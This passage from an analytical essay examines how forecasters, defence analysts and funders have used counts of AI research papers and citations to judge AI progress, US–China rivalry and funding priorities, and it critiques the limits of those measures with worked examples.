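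A low count doesn't explain why a topic is neglected. Under 1% of safety papers use evidence from deployed systems, which could reflect a lack of interest or a lack of access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outside researchers probably need legal protection before they can get suitable access to these systems, and must otherwise rely on partnerships. If access is the obstacle, paying for more researchers won't produce many more papers. The low count for control may have a different cause, since Anthropic's report devotes a long appendix to monitoring the company's own models. A funder who saw only the nine conference papers could pay for work that a company has already done.

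## How forecasters and funders have used these numbers

Several forecasters, defence analysts and funding agencies have counted papers to try to judge how fast AI is advancing, which country is ahead and where to put money. Most stated the limits of their numbers, but people who repeated the results sometimes left those limits out.

### Papers per hour

In 2019 a new AI preprint appeared on arXiv every 16 minutes on average. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, used that interval to measure the speed of AI innovation. They put the year's 33,396 AI preprints in order of submission, averaged the gaps between them and took the inverse. The result was an "innovation speed" of 3.817 preprints an hour, 148 times the 1994 figure.

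When the gaps are added up, every submission time except the first and the last cancels out:

average gap = (time of last paper − time of first paper) / (number of papers − 1)

Over a full year, the innovation speed is the number of arXiv papers divided by the number of hours, about 8,760. It therefore has the same faults as any other count of arXiv papers.

Tang and colleagues also report that preprints get cited sooner than they used to. Those from 2000 to 2007 were first cited after around 1.5 years, and those from 2019 after only 0.12 to 0.22 years. But the study came out in 2020, so it could not include any 2019 preprint first cited three years later. They acknowledge that their results describe only arXiv's data, and that some conferences told authors not to post papers before review. They advise AI researchers to pay more attention to quality than to speed.

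The number of AI preprints on arXiv had been growing tenfold every six years, or 47% a year. Tang and colleagues did not project that rate forward, but if it had continued, there would have been about 334,000 AI preprints in 2025. arXiv received about 27,700 submissions across all fields in October 2025, equivalent to 333,000 a year. Growth in AI preprints must therefore have slowed, while METR's time horizons kept doubling every seven months and then began doubling faster.

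### A date for the singularity

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, half-jokingly calculated when AI progress would become infinite. He collected five series: scores on a language-model test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour (abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems). He fitted a hyperbola to each:

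x(t) = k / (tₛ − t) + c

The hyperbola rises to infinity at the date tₛ. For each candidate date, Pedersen found the best values of the curve's other parameters, k and c, then looked for a date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Four series had no such date, because their fit kept improving as tₛ moved into the distant future, which makes the hyperbola practically a straight line over the data. Only the count of papers on emergence gave a date, in 2034.

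Pedersen concluded that the accelerating quantity was "human attention, not machine capability". He also showed that his calculation produced no date without the paper count. When he corrected three wrong test scores that a reader had found, the date did not change. TinyFish reported in a news brief that the date depended mostly on arXiv publications, but left out the point about human attention.

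The "singularity" date is doubtful even as a measure of attention, because fitting a hyperbola to ordinary exponential growth also produces one. If r is the second increase divided by the first in three consecutive yearly counts, the hyperbola through those counts reaches infinity (r + 1)/(r − 1) years after the middle year. For a series that grows by a steady 47% a year, r is 1.47 and the "singularity" comes 5.3 years after the middle year, although an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

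That is why the fit needs a share of all AI papers as a check. In this invented example, 1% of AI papers are about emergence every year:

| Year | All AI papers | Papers on emergence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 2024 | 73,500 | 735 | 1% |
| 2025 | 108,045 | 1,080 | 1% |

Extrapolating the number of papers on emergence gives a singularity in 2029, but extrapolating their share of all the field's papers does not, because interest in the topic has not changed relative to the rest of the field. If the real share also curved upwards, researchers would be turning to emergence at an increasing rate, though the share could never exceed 100%.

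Pedersen also took the logarithm of text per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, but not of the paper count. His remark that machines improve at a constant rate while people's excitement accelerates is therefore partly a result of the scales he chose. METR's time horizon, which was not among his five series, grows exponentially and would also have produced a date.

### Forecasting the counts themselves

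Other forecasters have tried to predict the number of papers. The forecasting site Metaculus (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear on arXiv that year. In its Foretell project, CSET put similar questions to a crowd of mainly graduate students. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) archive has the results.

| Papers on arXiv | Source | Crowd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2019 | Metaculus | 27,360 | 27,050 |
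| AI, July to September 2020 | Foretell | 10,793 | 10,808 |
| AI, July to December 2021 | Foretell | 63% chance of more than 30,000 | Fewer than 26,000 |
| Safety, February 2021 to February 2023 | Metaculus | 1,464 | 1,211 |

Forecasters could see most of the papers appear before the first two questions closed, so those forecasts are less impressive than they look. Metaculus accepted forecasts until the end of October 2019, and Foretell kept its question open until the day after the quarter ended. The next question closed on 1 July 2021, the first day of the period it covered. The crowd gave the correct range a probability of 1%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021).

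The definition of an AI paper can affect the count more than forecasting error does. Metaculus counted 27,050 AI papers for 2019, while Tang and colleagues counted 33,396 on the same server, a difference of 23%, or about twenty times the forecasting error.

CSET did not use these forecasts to measure capability. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, call the number of AI publications a common metric for the quantity of AI research. Foretell's forecasts fed into scenarios about relations between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry. The method looks for surprises:

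trend departure = (forecast − projection from past data) / confidence interval of the projection

American trade with China in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, a gap about 1.5 times the projection's $71 billion confidence interval. A surprise in the number of papers is harder to interpret. The 2021 count fell far short of what the crowd expected, but taking this as a sign that AI was stalling would have been a serious mistake, since ChatGPT was released less than a year later.

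*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) offers better evidence on whether forecasts of volume are informative about capability. For each of 69 questions with known answers, Prieto checked where the answer fell within the crowd's range of forecasts. If forecasts are unbiased, answers should fall toward the high end of that range about as often as the low end.

Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts were about right on average, but only because two errors cancelled. AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than the crowd expected, while the number of papers and the growth of computing fell short of its forecasts. A forecaster who lowered their benchmark forecasts because fewer papers appeared than expected would have made those forecasts worse. Prieto warns that half-yearly paper counts may depend mostly on conference deadlines, and that most of the questions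 ended before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Forecasters can also predict AI capability directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

Foretell's staff found another sign that paper counts were a poor guide to what companies were doing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* reports that American companies advertised for more AI researchers in 2020 but did not publish more AI papers. The analysis did not examine why.

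Forecasts of the number of AI safety papers have been too high so far. The count for Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published* (2021) was 17% below the median forecast, though within the range the crowd gave a 50% chance. A longer Metaculus question, which resolves on 31 December 2026, has an estimate of 7,121 papers for 2021 through 2026. If about 1,200 appeared in the first two years, reaching that estimate would take about 5,900 in the other four, or 2.4 times as many a year. Another Metaculus estimate is 14,500 papers for the ten years to February 2031. Even if both estimates prove accurate, they won't show whether models cheat less or resist misuse better.

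### China and the United States

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019), Cady and Etzioni analysed two million papers for the Allen Institute for AI. They ranked each year's AI papers by citations, calculated each country's share of the top papers and fitted a straight line to its share over the last five years. From these lines they projected that China would lead the US in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025.

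They called citations a noisy measure, assigned papers to countries partly by web address, and noted that the United States was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards. MIT Technology Review ran the bolder headline *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, but explained in the article that the study judged quality by citations.

The projection has held up fairly well. For Foretell's question about the top 1% in 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded an answer of 0.92 Chinese papers for every American one. In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg finds China ahead in the top 10% by 2022. In Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most-cited papers, China rose from 33 to 41 between 2021 and 2024, while America fell from 64 to 46. If both trends continued at the same rate, China would be ahead in 2025.

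It may be years before anyone can check the top 1% of papers for 2025, because those papers have had little time to collect citations. The data may also become unavailable before then. Foretell had to cancel the same question for 2022 because the dataset was no longer available, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of the dataset's sources, Microsoft Academic Graph, had stopped updating.

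Extrapolating past growth doesn't always work well. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) found in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* that China's total AI research output had grown faster than America's for years, then slowed when it reached parity. A forecaster who extended the earlier growth rates would have predicted a much larger Chinese lead.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses citation shares to compare countries across many technologies. For *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023) searched the Web of Science for papers on 44 technologies published from 2018 to 2022. China had the most papers among the top 10% by citations in 37 technologies, and the United States led in the other seven, including natural language processing. In The Strategist's 2026 update, also titled *ASPI's Critical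 Technology Tracker*, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, now including natural language processing.

ASPI describes the tracker as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future technological level. As a warning, Gaida and colleagues note that China produced 48% of the high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, yet Chinese-made engines reportedly had reliability problems.

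China's progress on hypersonic missiles reportedly surprised American intelligence in August 2021. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that its Critical Technology Tracker would have made this less surprising, but the tracker's data run to 2022, so some of the papers came after the surprise. The tracker also shows China ahead in 37 of 44 fields, which gives an intelligence agency little reason to single out hypersonic missiles.

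Another problem is that researchers tend to cite papers from their own country. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge that this helps countries with many papers. It also helps countries whose output is growing fast. In the invented example below, each recent paper cites ten earlier ones. When authors favour their own country, they reserve five of the ten references for it and spread the others evenly.

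| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | 100 | 100 |
| Recent papers | 200 | 100 |
| Citations per earlier paper, no home preference | 15 | 15 |
| Citations per earlier paper, with home preference | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Foreign citations only, with home preference | 2.5 | 5 |

Dropping same-country citations, the obvious correction, makes country B look twice as good, because citations from A's many new papers then count only toward B. Counting only citations from third countries would treat A and B alike. China's measured lead would probably shrink, but ASPI's published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

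The United States and China rank differently when compared by their AI systems instead of their papers. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us About the State* reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. By then, China had taken the lead in high-impact papers on language processing.

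ASPI's claim is about the future, so it's fairer to compare older papers with newer systems. China already led in machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2022, and its models had nearly caught up by 2026, which fits the claim. But Chinese companies could also have caught up by learning from published American work, which wouldn't require China to lead in papers.

Gaida and colleagues use the tracker to argue that governments should consider sovereign wealth funds worth 0.5% to 0.7% of gross national income to finance research and new companies. The US State Department partly funded their report. The report's count of high-impact papers is a reason to look more closely at a field, but it can't show whether that field lacks researchers, factories or customers.

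### When papers earn money

Paying people for a high score changes what the score measures. Suppose a researcher's score is the sum of two independent parts: the quality of their work, and the effort they put into the score itself, for example by splitting papers or choosing journals that count. The correlation between score and quality is

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is how much researchers differ in quality and σ_e how much they differ in that extra effort. If σ_q is 3 and σ_e is 1, the correlation is 0.95. If a bonus leads some researchers to chase the score and σ_e rises to 4, the correlation falls to 0.60. The average score goes up, even though nobody's work has improved.

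From the 1990s, Chinese universities judged researchers by their papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (SCI), part of the Web of Science. Some paid up to 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for a single paper. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science reports that Chinese articles in SCI journals rose by 375% in a decade, or about 17% a year. By 2018, researchers in China produced a quarter of the content in top SCI journals, but only 5% of the content in journals covered only by other Web of Science indexes.

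The rewards can't explain all of the growth, since China also trained more scientists and spent more on research. Comparing the indexes gives better evidence of the rewards' effect, because these researchers published far more in the journals where papers earned rewards. That comparison is still imperfect, as two of the other indexes cover the social sciences and humanities, where Chinese scholars may have other reasons to publish in Chinese.

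In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. They also banned hiring or promotion based solely on the number of papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Shu and Larivière's *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (2022) reported that the change had not altered how researchers published.

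Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* suggests why. Sixteen provincial science departments repeated the new priorities in their own documents, but none offered an alternative to the SCI. A university that stops paying cash for papers may still need to choose between 200 job applicants, and counting their papers remains the easiest way to do it. Two years is also a short time to judge the reform, since many papers from 2021 came from projects that began under the old rules.

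ASPI's tracker also depends on how researchers responded to publication bonuses. Gaida and colleagues cite the bonuses as a reason to expect the Web of Science to contain China's most important work, even though it misses many domestic journals. That's reasonable, but it also means China's researchers were paid to do well in the data ASPI uses to compare countries. An analyst could estimate the effect of the bonuses by comparing universities that ended them at different times, as with patent subsidies.

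ASPI keeps its tracker's search terms secret to stop countries and institutions from manipulating later editions. This makes manipulation harder but also prevents outsiders from checking which papers the tracker includes. Researchers can still seek more citations without knowing the search terms.

### Predicting which topics will grow

CSET has tried to help funders by predicting where research will expand. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) sorted 104.9 million documents into 126,915 research clusters by their citation links. In 600 of these clusters, more than half the papers were about AI. The paper predicted that 161 of the 600 would have "extreme growth", meaning that each cluster's share of the world's papers would rise by at least 8% a year from May 2020 to May 2023.

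Their formula adds up four standardised measures:

score = 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.113 × leading sources + 0.1 × citation vitality

Paper vitality is the average of 1/(age + 1) over a cluster's papers, so a cluster of newer papers scores higher. Growth stage is high if the cluster's share of world output peaked recently. The leading sources score is based on the number of papers in 250 top journals and conferences. Citation vitality is high when the citations are recent.

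Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the method on earlier years with the critical success index:

CSI = correct predictions / (correct predictions + false alarms + misses)

The average critical success index (CSI) was 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters, with AI results ranging from 0.08 to 0.43 depending on how the program happened to form the clusters. If 161 AI clusters really did have extreme growth, a CSI of 0.19 would mean that about 51 of the 161 predictions were correct. Picking 161 of the 600 AI clusters at random would get 43 right on average. The method beats random picking by much more across all of science, where extreme growth is rare and random picks would almost always be wrong.

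To compare funders, Rahkovsky and colleagues listed the clusters where each funder supported more than its usual share of papers, then counted how many of those clusters were on the extreme-growth list.

| Funder | Share of its clusters predicted to have extreme growth |
|---|---|
| European Research Council | 36.2% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 35.0% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 30.7% |
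| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 30.0% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 26.7% |
| European Commission | 21.9% |
| All AI clusters | 26.8% |

The NSF is 13 percentage points ahead of the European Commission in clusters predicted to have extreme growth. But if 51 predictions were correct, those clusters would have a 32% chance of extreme growth, compared with 25% for the others. The NSF's expected lead in clusters that actually have extreme growth would then be less than one point.

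Rahkovsky and colleagues do not rank the funders by merit. They say that the method needs more testing before agencies rely on it, that many papers don't name a funder, and that growth may not be a funder's priority. Japan, for example, supports robots for elderly care whether or not the topic is growing.

Some of the predictions look good in hindsight. The highest-ranked language clusters included text completion and conversation models, two or three years before chatbots became popular. But nearly half of the extreme-growth clusters were in computer vision, and only 12% were in language processing. A funder that divided its money in those proportions would have put about four times as much into vision as into language processing just before the boom in language models.

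Analysts still use fast-growing clusters to argue for funding. In *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, Batalis concludes that the NIH and NSF play a major role in American research that combines AI and biology, and that China could take the lead if American efforts fade. Acknowledgements in papers are good evidence of who funded the research. Estimating what would happen without that money also requires knowing how many of the projects could have found another funder, and Rahkovsky and colleagues leave that question open.

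If funders started to reward predicted growth, researchers could raise it by splitting their findings across more papers. A cluster of ten papers that are all four years old has a paper vitality of 0.2. Adding ten new papers raises it to 0.6. Splitting the findings from those ten new papers across 20 papers instead raises it to 0.73 and also increases the cluster's share of world output.

Funding could also make the predictions come true, since a topic that receives new grants will usually produce more papers. The forecasts would then seem to become more accurate even if the formula had not improved. To test for this, a funder could give extra money to a random half of the predicted clusters and see whether the other half also grew.
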